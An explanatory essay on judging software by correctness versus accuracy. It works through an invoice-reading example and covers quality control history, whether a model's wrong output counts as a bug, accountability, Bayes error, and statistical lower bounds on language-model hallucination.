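# Accuracy and correctness: why AI components are judged by how often they fail

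## Two ways of judging quality: the program and the production line

Correctness and accuracy are two measures of how well software does its job. A specification defines the right output for each permitted input, and a component is correct if it meets its specification on all of those inputs. Its accuracy is the share of test cases on which its output is right. A single wrong output is enough to make a component incorrect, while a component with very high accuracy may still give wrong outputs every day.

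Engineers traditionally judge a conventional program, whose instructions people write, by whether it is correct. They judge a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, by how often it fails. Learned components include classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and language models, which produce text. Many systems contain both kinds of part, and the output of one is often the input to the other.

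Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a day as scanned pages. A learned component, the reader, finds the amount payable on each page. A conventional function then computes the tax from that amount and the invoice date, which the supplier types into a form. The function needs the date because tax rates have changed over the years. It returns a wrong sum whenever the supplier has typed the year with two digits, a format that the specification allows. The reader has an accuracy of 99 percent, so it misreads about 1 invoice in 100, and the misreadings are scattered over many suppliers and layouts. The company will repair the tax function, but it will measure how often the reader fails. These two responses come from separate engineering traditions.

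### From defect to failure

Everyday speech uses "fault", "error" and "failure" more or less interchangeably. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, gave the three words the separate meanings that are now standard. A fault is a cause of trouble. In software it is typically a flaw in the code or the design, which programmers also call a bug or a defect. An error is a part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. A failure is an event, the moment at which the service that users receive departs from the correct service. (People who work on machine learning often use "error" for any wrong output, which in this scheme is a failure.)

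A defect has no effect until some input activates it and it produces an error. If the error carries through the computation to the output, the result is a failure. In the tax function, for example, one line puts "19" in front of any two-digit year. This defect does no harm as long as suppliers type "2026". When an invoice dated 03.04.26 arrives, the function stores the year as 1926, an error that nobody outside the program can see. It then looks for the 1926 rate, uses the oldest one in its table and returns the wrong tax, which is a failure. If the goods have always been exempt, the same error causes no failure, because the tax is zero whichever year is stored.

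The chain also continues from one component to the next. Suppose the reader passes 7,150 to the tax function when the page has 1,750. Avižienis and colleagues would call the reader's failure an external fault for the tax function, which then computes the right tax on the wrong amount. The company sends out a wrong figure even though the tax function worked as its programmer intended.

A function can follow its specification and still fail, because the specification may be faulty. If the specification's writer forgot the reduced rate for books, the function will overcharge booksellers while following the specification exactly. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, and accept that failures can therefore be disputable and may take judgment to identify.

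In software testing, an oracle is the person, rule or program that decides whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to William Howden in 1978. It compares real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but which nobody can have except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right.

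For the tax function, the company can come close to both. An accountant with the rate tables can work out the proper tax for any amount and date, and so could a second program. Simple partial checks also help, such as confirming that doubling the amount doubles the tax, apart from rounding. The reader can't be checked this way, because a program that could reliably tell the right amount from the scanned page would itself be the reader the company is trying to build. So a clerk has to look at the page, and Barr and colleagues note that people remain the last resort wherever no automatic oracle is adequate. Clerks also make mistakes, so strictly speaking the reader's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the clerks.

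### Training, testing and the accuracy score

The invoice reader was built from examples. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020) describes supervised learning as starting with many inputs and their corresponding outputs, called labels. The learning algorithm then searches for the best approximation to the function that connects them. Our company might start with 55,000 old invoices for which clerks had already entered the amounts. It sets aside 5,000 at random and uses the other 50,000 as the training set.

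During training, a program runs the reader on an invoice, compares the result with the label and slightly adjusts the reader's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to bring the result closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. Nobody writes a rule such as "take the figure to the right of the word Total". If the finished reader behaves as though it had such a rule, that behaviour came from the examples.

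The company then freezes the parameters and runs the reader on the 5,000 invoices it had put aside, the test set. Suppose the reader's amount matches the clerk's on 4,950 of them:

accuracy = cases judged right / cases tested = 4,950 / 5,000 = 99 percent

The test invoices have to be ones the component has not seen before, because a component that had only memorised its training pages would score perfectly on those pages and be useless on new ones. Santhanam adds that the test data should resemble what the business will meet, both in the values that occur and in how often they occur. A score from typed invoices, for example, is poor evidence about handwritten ones. He also points out that accuracy relates only to "functional correctness", one of more than two dozen quality attributes in ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality.

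### The software tradition: find the defect and remove it

According to Santhanam, a key assumption of conventional quality management is that people know at design time which inputs should produce which outputs. Testers can then recognise any departure from the expected output, and developers can trace it to a cause. They open a record of each defect, debug the program, fix it, close the record and count the defect. A record can start with a design review, a test of a single function, a test of the assembled system or a customer complaint.

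This routine would easily handle the two-digit year. An accountant notices that the tax on one invoice is far too low and opens a record. A developer runs the function on the same invoice, gets the same wrong sum, and traces the calculation back to the line that adds "19". She changes the line, adds a test with a two-digit year so that the mistake cannot return unnoticed, and closes the record. It hardly matters how many invoices the defect had affected, because one was enough to reveal it and the fix corrects every later invoice with a two-digit year.

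This is still how the industry works. Goruslu (2026), in *Learning from Past Mistakes*, studied a large company that builds web-based systems for government, finance and healthcare. Its testers and developers spent much of their time finding and fixing defects, which they largely treated as isolated incidents to close. Goruslu thinks this is wasteful because the same mistakes keep returning, and proposes tracing groups of defects to the human errors behind them. The proposal is still based on the assumption that every defect comes from somebody's mistake and that somebody could have prevented it.

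The ideal behind the routine is a program with no defects left. At the 1968 NATO conference that made "software engineering" a common term, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called testing "a very inefficient way of convincing oneself" that a program is correct. He held that correctness depends on how people design the program. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) recounts the meeting and reports that two other participants, Llewelyn and Wickens, wanted customers to be able to measure software by experiment, with as many trials as their desired confidence required. Software engineering has therefore included a statistical approach from early on. Avižienis and colleagues also take this approach when they define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Engineers still normally responded to individual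 defects by repairing them.

### The factory tradition: tolerate a stated share

Manufacturers had given up on exactness long before. According to Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), when interchangeable parts were introduced around 1787, makers tried to produce every part to exact dimensions. By about 1840 they had relaxed this to a single limit, which they checked with a gauge that the part had to fit. By about 1870 they were setting an upper and a lower limit and accepting anything in between. They had found that they could not make parts exactly alike, that they did not need to, and that trying cost too much.

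Occasionally a piece falls outside limits of this kind and is rejected. Scrapping it and looking for the cause both cost money. Shewhart, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, therefore wanted to reduce the share of bad pieces only until further control would cost as much as it saved, even if some pieces were still bad at that point.

Shewhart's earlier book, *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), explains why some variation always remains. His example is a person writing a row of a's and trying to make them all alike. The letters still differ because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and there are many other influences that nobody could list. He called such unknown influences chance causes. Others, which he called assignable causes, stand out enough for an engineer to find and remove them. The practical problem is to tell from the figures which kind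 is causing the variation.

He illustrated it with a year of inspections of two kinds of apparatus, each about 1 percent defective on average, the same rate as our invoice reader. Inspectors found 15 defective pieces among 498 of the first kind in May, and 13 among 465 in October. Both months fell outside the limits that Shewhart derived from past experience, so he would look for a cause. The second kind had a month with a similar defect rate, 3 pieces out of 99, but he would not look for a cause there, because chance alone makes the rate vary more in small samples. As engineers used the method to find and remove assignable causes, the average share of defective pieces across about thirty items of telephone equipment fell from 1.4 percent in 1923–24 to 0.8 percent in 1926.

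Two of Shewhart's colleagues at Bell turned the same outlook into a rule for accepting goods. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect the buyer of a batch at the least expense in inspection. They published the working tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941). They measure a batch by its "fraction defective", so a batch of 1,000 lamps in which 10 are too dim is 1 percent defective. In one of their plans, an inspector examines 170 pieces from a batch of 1,000. If no more than 2 are bad, the buyer accepts the whole batch, and otherwise the inspector examines the rest. Dodge and Romig state that the purpose is not to make sure that each piece conforms.

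Sometimes manufacturers cannot test every item because the test destroys it. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute, uses the example of wartime bullets. Test-firing every bullet would leave none to ship, but testing none would risk bullets failing in battle. Dodge and Romig cautioned, however, that sampling may be the wrong method where a characteristic is vital to how the product works and inspectors can feasibly check every piece.

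The two traditions use the word "defect" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Programmers use it for the cause of a failure, the faulty line that makes outputs go wrong, while Dodge and Romig use it for the outcome, such as a lamp that is too dim. A factory "defect rate" of 1 percent means that 1 percent of the items are bad, whether or not anyone could identify the flaw behind each of them.

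### Learned components between the two

A learned component is software, and Santhanam insists on this. Other programs call it through the usual interfaces, and its owners have to manage versions, releases and incidents as they would for any other component. What it lacks is the knowledge at design time on which the repair routine depends. Nobody has written down which output should follow from each possible arrangement of ink on a scanned page. Santhanam concludes that there is "no simple way to define a defect" in such a component. An image recogniser that labels some cats as dogs is behaving as its statistics allow. When he goes through the routines of quality management and lists what changes, the first question he puts under the heading of defect management is whether the model's accuracy is adequate for the purpose. That is the factory's question, now put to a piece of software. (Whether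 a wrong prediction can ever count as a bug is a separate argument.)

A clerk reports that the reader has returned 1,250, the subtotal, from an invoice whose total is 1,500. The developer can probably reproduce the failure, as she did with the tax function, but she will find no line to correct, because the same parameters produce the right answer on 99 of every 100 invoices. She can add the page to the training set with its proper label and retrain the reader. But retraining can change how the reader handles every page, so the new version may get this page right and misread another that the old version handled well. To learn whether the reader has improved, she has to count its errors again on invoices that were not in its training set.

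The company also learns very different amounts from a single error report in the two cases. One wrong tax sum shows that every taxable invoice with a two-digit year is at risk. The company learns almost nothing from one misread amount, because at an error rate of 1 in 100 it already expected about a hundred misreadings that day.

A change in the error rate would be new information. Shewhart called a quality "controlled" when past experience allows people to predict, within limits, how it will vary, and the 1 percent figure is useful to the company only while the rate is controlled in this sense. Santhanam warns that a learned component's behaviour can drift in operation when it receives data unlike any it has processed before. Suppose clerks check a sample of the reader's output every day, find around 1 percent of it wrong for months, and then one day find 3 percent. The company now has good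 reason to look for an assignable cause, perhaps a large supplier's new invoice layout or dirt on the scanner glass, which someone can clean off.

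## When a wrong output is a defect and when it is not

A misread invoice is a failure, but it is harder to say whether it also indicates a defect that somebody should repair. Many people who build learned components say it usually doesn't, and their argument starts from what it means for a program to be correct.

### What correctness means

Let D be the set of permitted inputs, and let S(x, y) mean that the specification accepts y as an output for the input x. A program P is correct if

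for every x in D, S(x, P(x)) is true.

For the tax function, x is an amount together with a date, and S accepts only the tax that follows from the rate tables. Because of the words "for every", one invoice dated 03.04.26 with the wrong tax proves that the function is incorrect. Proving it correct requires either testing every permitted input or proving mathematically that the function handles them all, because even after a million right results, an untried input could fail.

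A specification can allow more than one output for the same input. If the tax rules let a company round half a cent up or down, both results satisfy S. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products around learned components, notes that programmers tolerate approximate or varying results only where the specification explicitly allows them.

Correctness is also relative to the specification. Kästner's example is a function that takes a date and returns the next day in the Gregorian calendar. If the customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the function is useless to them but still correct. Engineers therefore verify a program by comparing it with its specification, and validate it by asking whether the program and its specification meet the customer's needs. The tax function that turns 26 into 1926 fails verification. The function that overcharges booksellers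 because its specification is faulty passes verification but fails validation.

### The argument that a wrong output is not a bug

The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A defect is a departure from a specification.
2. People use learned components for tasks where nobody can write a specification that settles each case.
3. So a single wrong output from a learned component is not by itself a defect.
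4. So people should judge the component by how well it fits its purpose.

*Model Correctness and Accuracy*, slides from a Carnegie Mellon University course that Kästner teaches with Sherry Wu, illustrates the difference with a tax computation and a cancer detector. The comment above the tax function describes its task and cites the part of the US tax code that contains the rules. A single wrong deduction is a bug, even if the function is right for 98 percent of users. The comment above the cancer detector has only question marks where the specification should be. Doctors can describe the task and supply scans with known diagnoses, but they cannot write down rules that settle whether "cancer" is the right output for a given scan. If they could, a programmer could probably have used those rules, and the hospital would not need a learned component.

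Kästner says in his book that a developer would count the detector's mistakes and look at how they are distributed, rather than write a separate test for each patient and reject the detector as soon as one test failed. He recommends dropping the term "model bug" and speaking of accuracy or fit instead.

For Kästner, the difference is that the detector has no specification, so developers have nothing to verify it against and can only validate it. He quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and gives the example of Newton's laws of motion, which people use for everyday calculations even though they give wrong answers near the speed of light. He also rules out two other explanations. Chance does not explain the difference, because most trained models return the same output whenever they receive the same input, so running the detector again on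 a misjudged scan would not help. Tolerance does not explain it either, because companies often leave a known bug in a conventional program when the repair would cost too much, and everyone still calls it a bug.

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) distinguishes two ways in which a scientific model, such as one that forecasts storm surges, can be adequate. A model is adequate in one instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose, and how likely it has to be depends partly on what is at stake. A misread invoice shows that the invoice reader was inadequate on one occasion, but a single reading, right or wrong, does not show whether it is adequate for that type of use.

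Parker holds that adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances. A model with very accurate equations may explain nothing to users who cannot follow them. A forecasting model may work well with one method of estimating the starting conditions and badly with another whose errors it amplifies. At 99 percent accuracy, the invoice reader could well be adequate for a rough forecast of next month's payments but inadequate for paying suppliers automatically. If a clerk checks every amount against the purchase order before the money goes out, the reader may be adequate for payments too.

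### Whether every defect departs from a specification

The first premise is stricter than ordinary practice. Santhanam defines a defect as behaviour that does not meet the expectation, and expectations can be unwritten. If the invoice reader crashed whenever someone scanned a page upside down, developers would call that a bug without checking whether a specification forbids it. Kästner says that complete specifications are rare and that engineers routinely work with vague or partial ones. He adds in his course slides that people often judge conventional software, too, by whether it is good enough for its purpose. So the lack of a full specification cannot be the whole reason for treating a misread invoice differently from a wrong tax sum.

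Researchers who study bugs in machine learning do not agree on what counts as a bug either. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) counts any inadequacy in a learned component's behaviour as a fault, which could include a misread invoice. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) says a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because no deep learning model can guarantee 100 percent accuracy. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes the same view and calls misclassifications "failure cases".

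Santhanam excuses the image recogniser that takes some cats for dogs, but later in the same paper he cites this mistake as evidence of "bugs in the model itself" and lists possible causes, such as a badly chosen network structure. The two passages are consistent if we distinguish the failure from its cause. The wrong label is a failure in both, but it may or may not result from a mistake that a developer could correct, and we cannot tell which from the label alone.

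### Whether there is really no specification

The second premise is too strong if we take it literally, because it implies that no output could be wrong, and then the company could not have measured an accuracy of 99 percent. Clerks determine the right output for each page. The sentence "Return the amount payable that is printed on the page" is close to a specification for the reader, and a clerk can apply it to almost any invoice. But nobody can write a set of rules that a conventional program could use to find the amount on every page.

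Tasks differ a good deal in how easy it is to tell whether an output is wrong. Experts may disagree about a scan, so a cancer detector's developers have no fully reliable set of right answers. Many different summaries of the same email discussion may be acceptable. Invoice reading is easier to judge, so the claim that the task has no specification is weaker there.

Kästner accepts that labelled examples can serve as partial specifications. Each of the company's 5,000 test invoices specifies one output for one input, and the invoice reader gave a different output on 50 of them. By the strict definition, the invoice reader is incorrect. The company has known this since the test but uses it anyway because it never required all 5,000 amounts to match.

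This suggests a better reason for the argument's first conclusion than the lack of a specification. A single misreading need not count as a defect if the company asked only for a low rate of misreadings and no developer can identify a flaw whose repair would correct that page without risking errors on others. These conditions depend on the company and the component, so they may not hold elsewhere. A company that required every amount to be correct would have reason to reject the same component.

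Some wrong outputs also break rules that anyone can write down. An amount payable is never negative, provided that the company handles credit notes separately, and it never has three decimal places. If the reader returns −1,500, anyone can tell that it is wrong without looking at the page. A few lines of conventional code could have stopped the number from reaching the tax function, and leaving them out was a design flaw. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) argues that developers should specify and verify requirements for learned components, particularly in safety-critical uses, where one unforeseen mistake can be disastrous. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a framework because the field still needs a systematic process for this. Simple rules catch only some errors, however. If the reader returns the subtotal of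 1,250 instead of the total of 1,500, it breaks neither rule.

### Ordinary bugs in learned components

Building a learned component also takes a lot of conventional code to collect the training examples, run the training and pass new inputs to the trained component. Any of this code can contain an ordinary bug, and the resulting wrong output may look exactly like a statistical error.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, catalogued what goes wrong in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. They point out that a network can misbehave even when its code has no bugs, because someone chose bad training settings or used training examples that do not represent the real inputs. They count both mistakes as faults. They examined 1,059 items from GitHub, where developers share code and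 report problems, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They identified 92 kinds of fault, 27 of which came only from the interviews.

Humbatova and colleagues left generic programming errors, such as a loop that stops at the wrong point, out of the list. These errors are very common in the same projects. In the first random sample of 100 reports and fixes that they inspected, 97 were about generic programming bugs unrelated to the use of deep-learning libraries.

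In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) sampled 386 reports and fixes from 40 open-source systems that contain a learned component. They decided that 158 were not real bugs, including users' questions, automatic messages, and problems that nobody could reproduce or that developers had closed without a fix. Of the remaining 228 bugs, 109 affected the learned component and 119 affected other parts of the system. About half of the 109 caused a crash, and 39 percent made the component do the wrong thing. Nearly three quarters of the 109 fitted none of the causes on the first list the researchers used. Among these, the most common causes on a second list were errors in the program's logic (37 percent) and wrong configuration (19 percent).

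Both studies show that developers find and repair many flaws in learned components, so "the model is statistical" is a poor reason to stop looking. But the researchers started from problems that developers had reported, discussed or fixed, rather than tracing a sample of wrong outputs to their causes. Their figures therefore don't show what percentage of misread invoices are due to bugs.

Faults in the data are especially easy to mistake for ordinary error. *Machine Learning with Requirements* describes how, in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained programs on chest scans from Covid patients and, for comparison, on a widely used set of scans from children. The resulting programs distinguished adults from children. The wrong diagnoses from such a program all have one cause, which the developers could have removed by choosing other scans, even though each might look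 like bad luck on its own.

The same thing could happen to the invoice company. Suppose some suppliers write one thousand seven hundred and fifty as 1.750,00, and the script that exports the clerks' amounts for training takes the full stop for a decimal point and records 1.75 as the label. The reader then learns to return 1.75 for such pages. The test would not reveal the mistake, because the company took its test invoices from the same export, so the test program would count 1.75 as right. A clerk would notice it only by comparing the output with the page.

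### Who answers for an expected error

Some critics worry more about how people use the definition of a defect than about the definition itself. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. One was the habit of treating bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", so that nobody had to answer for the harm they did. She was writing about conventional software, so people were making this excuse before learned components were widely used.

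Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that machine learning has made the excuse more believable. In 1996 people could often see through it. Today many experts would agree that some misclassifications are inherent in the method, and there are limits to how accurate a learned component can become. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a promised accuracy of 94 percent. If the detector meets that figure, its developers can say that each missed tumour was among the errors they expected. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug and avoid admitting negligence. If the injured person rejects one excuse, a developer could also switch to the other.

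Cooper and colleagues object that the margin of error results from human decisions. People chose the training data and the type of model, decided that 94 percent was enough, and put the detector into use. What counts as unavoidable also changes over time. Some bugs that programmers once thought inevitable are now signs of careless work, because debugging tools have improved. Similarly, many researchers developed training methods to reduce unfair discrimination by learned components, rather than accept it as an unavoidable effect of biased data, and came to expect such efforts from others.

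This objection shows that someone can be responsible for a misread invoice even when it is not a defect, but it does not show that every misread invoice is a defect. The managers of the invoice company know that about a hundred amounts will be wrong every day. If they still pay suppliers automatically, they have chosen to accept those errors, even though they did not choose which suppliers would suffer.

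One reply is that a published rate can itself be a commitment. The company could promise its suppliers to read at least 99 percent of each month's invoices correctly, and have clerks check a random sample. That promise would be a specification for the month's output as a whole. If the company read only 97 percent correctly, it would fail to meet the specification and could no longer dismiss the shortfall as an unlucky bug. Cooper and colleagues accept part of this. They value standards of care, the agreed rules for sound engineering work, because such standards make expectations concrete and give people a baseline for judging departures.

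The promise does less for the individual supplier. If the company reads 99.1 percent of the invoices correctly, it has kept its promise, but a supplier who received 1,250 instead of 1,500 is still 250 short. A published rate may even make the supplier's complaint easier to dismiss. Cooper and colleagues warn that a technical statement of expected behaviour does not settle when someone must correct a deviation from it. For some harms they favour strict liability, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if nobody can show that it did anything wrong. The invoice company could start more simply by promising to correct any misread amount within a few days of a complaint.

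### Six invoice errors

Here is how the distinctions apply to six errors that the company might find.

| Error | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tax function stores the year 26 as 1926 and applies an old rate. | Defect | The specification allows two-digit years, and a developer can repair the line. |
| The reader returns −1,500 for an ordinary invoice, and the tax function accepts it. | Defect | The number breaks a rule that anyone could have written down, and nobody programmed the check. |
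| The reader returns 1.75 for every page that shows 1.750,00. | Defect | The export script produced wrong labels, and a developer can correct the script and retrain the reader. |
| The reader returns the subtotal on one page, while the overall error rate stays at 1 percent. | Expected error | The company asked for a low error rate, and no developer can find a separate flaw behind this page. |
| A small supplier adopts a new layout, and the reader misreads 8 of its 20 invoices a day. The overall rate hardly moves. | Unclear | The training examples no longer represent this supplier's invoices, but the company still meets its overall rate. |
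| Someone has corrected a total by hand. The reader returns the printed figure, and two clerks disagree about which amount is payable. | Unclear | Nobody has settled what the right output is. |

Humbatova and colleagues could reasonably call the small supplier's case a fault, since they count unrepresentative training examples as one. Under Kästner's approach, the company would ask whether an invoice reader with this weakness still suits the company's purpose. It could decide this in advance by requiring a minimum accuracy for each supplier as well as for all invoices together. The company cannot say whether the reader got the handwritten correction wrong until it has a rule for which figure is payable.

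## Why a learned component is expected to make errors

The managers of the invoice company expect about a hundred misreadings a day, but the accuracy score doesn't show why the errors happen or how many are preventable. Some errors come from pages that any reader would misread. Others come from the training examples, the design of the component or the way it picks an answer, and people can often remove these.

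### Where the errors come from

A coffee stain can make it unclear whether an amount on a page is 1,750 or 1,150. A learned component that reads the page has to return one of them, though nothing on the page favours either. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from a US scientific advisory body, gives similar examples from computer vision, such as distant objects and cameras in fog. More training does not help in these cases because the input lacks the information needed to tell the possibilities apart.

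When a layout is rare, the information is on the page, but the reader has had too few examples to learn from. If one supplier's layout appears on 1 invoice in 10,000, the training set of 50,000 contains about five such pages. As the National Academies explain, training tends to reach a low average error by trading worse results on rare cases for better ones on common cases. The company can counter this by collecting more pages with the rare layout.

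A component can also learn a pattern that holds in the training examples only by accident. The National Academies describe a program for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If the amount payable is the last figure on nearly every training page, the invoice reader may learn to return the last figure. It will then fail when a supplier prints a late-payment fee below the amount payable. Once somebody notices the pattern, adding training pages that break it should fix the problem.

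Sometimes a component makes errors because its design does not suit the task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models process text as tokens, pieces that often contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

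Language models can also go wrong through random choice. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the invoice reader is a language model, and on certain faint pages it gives one amount a probability of 95 percent and another 5 percent. Suppose also that the likelier amount is right on 95 percent of these pages. A program that always takes the likelier amount is wrong 5 percent of the time. A program that draws at random is wrong more often:

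0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent

The company can get rid of the extra 4.5 points by switching off the random choice, but the 5 percent will remain.

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Willison (2024), write that people expect AI in consumer products to work deterministically, as software does. If the model had not picked its answers with some randomness, it would have given the same date each time, as people expect, but that date could still have been wrong.

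### The lowest error any classifier can reach

Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of input the Bayes error. The invoice reader counts as a classifier if we treat each possible amount as a category. Imagine an ideal reader that has the exact probability of every amount for every page. The best it can do is return the likeliest amount each time, and it will be wrong whenever one of the others is right. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula:

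Bayes error = average over all inputs x of (1 − highest p(c | x))

Here p(c | x) is the probability that c is the right answer for the input x.

Suppose 2 percent of invoices are so smudged that two amounts are equally likely, and the other 98 percent are perfectly clear. The highest probability is 0.5 on a smudged page and 1 on a clear one, so:

Bayes error = 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.98 × (1 − 1) = 0.01

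Of 10,000 invoices, 200 are smudged, and even the best possible reader would misread about 100 of those. No reader can therefore get below 1 percent error on these invoices, however many examples the company trains it on. The lowest possible error for the tax function is zero, because the amount and the date always determine the tax.

This floor applies to the long-run average. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests models on problems with exactly known probabilities, notes that accuracy on one finite test can exceed the limit. The company's 5,000 test invoices would include about 100 smudged ones, and a reader that happened to guess 60 of them right would score 99.2 percent.

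The Bayes error, often called irreducible error to distinguish it from the reducible error above it, is irreducible only for a given input. If the company also gave the reader the purchase order, and this made one of the two amounts 90 percent likely on each smudged page, the Bayes error would fall to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 percent. A clean copy of each smudged invoice would bring it to zero. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* proposes deliberately raising the Bayes error to protect data from unwanted training.

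*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) points out that the lowest achievable error on a real task, the Bayes error, is hard to find because the true probabilities are rarely known. One classic way to estimate it uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) recounts Cover and Hart's 1967 proof that, as the number of examples grows without limit, this classifier's error is at most twice the Bayes error. The error can double, as with the faint pages above, because copying the label of a nearly identical page amounts to drawing one of the possible answers at random. If such a classifier levelled off at 3 percent error, the Bayes error would be at least 1.5 percent. With limited examples, the result is only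 a rough guide.

### Why language models produce false statements

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements from a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower limit on how often certain models produce them. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from other facts.

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal training data, with no false statements and at most one such fact per document. They also assume that false statements of this kind far outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the data indicates which unseen statements are true. The limit is high only if the model is close to calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements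 it produces with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average.

The argument then has three steps:

1. Some facts appear exactly once in the training data. Their share is a good estimate of how often the next document would contain a fact that is missing from the data, because if many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet.
2. A calibrated model has to produce unseen statements about as often as they occur in real text.
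3. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no basis for picking the true ones. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones.

This gives the limit:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. That minimum gets closer to exactly 20 percent as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. For facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday, the minimum error rate is close to zero.

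Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They compared producing valid statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Their recognition test contains valid statements and randomly chosen errors in equal parts. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They proved that

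model's error rate ≥ 2 × error rate in the recognition test − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. To see where the 2 comes from, take a single false statement that passes. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid statements that the test wrongly rejects count through calibration. The model has to produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text, and because few of the possible ones are valid, it mostly produces false ones.

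Neither paper concludes that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have completed just the first stage of training, learning to predict text. That stage makes models calibrated, but later training can change this. Their example of a system that never hallucinates uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system almost never produces most of the statements that occur in real text, so it is badly calibrated and the limit does not apply to it.

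Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support both parts of the theory. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made calibration worse and in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

### Replies and newer results

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model cannot avoid hallucinating simply by giving up calibration. If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be true, then each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. Any model that ever produces unseen statements will therefore almost certainly produce false ones, and more training data alone does not change this. A model can avoid this only by keeping to statements from its training data. The database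 that otherwise answers "I don't know" can do this if its answers, including "I don't know", are in the training data.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because it leaves almost no room for discovery. Yet language models do make discoveries. The paper mentions that models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore separate out candidate statements that the training data make plausible but don't prove or disprove. If each candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, a model that draws on them should make one discovery for every false statement. At 90 percent, it should make nine.

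The same objection applies to the invoice reader. It has never seen tomorrow's invoices, but the ink on a clear page makes one amount far more likely than the rest. Kalai and Vempala themselves see no clear statistical reason why a model must make false statements about a document it has been given, if someone can check its answers against the document and discard the wrong ones. No one can check an answer this way when the invoice is smudged.

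Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* why a model can make errors even when it has seen every fact it needs. Their model only has to recognise whether a statement is one of those facts, but if its memory is too small to store them all exactly, it has to make some errors. When they score the model on the probabilities it gives, the best use of the memory is to recognise all the true statements and accept some false ones with equal confidence. Looking facts up in an external database removes this limit.

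### From "some error" to "this much error"

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that hallucinations "cannot be completely eliminated" and that users of these models should manage the risk. Even so, the present error rate is unavoidable only if the lowest achievable rate is close to it. If the best possible reader misread one invoice in a million, some error would be unavoidable, but a rate of 1 percent would be 10,000 times higher than necessary.

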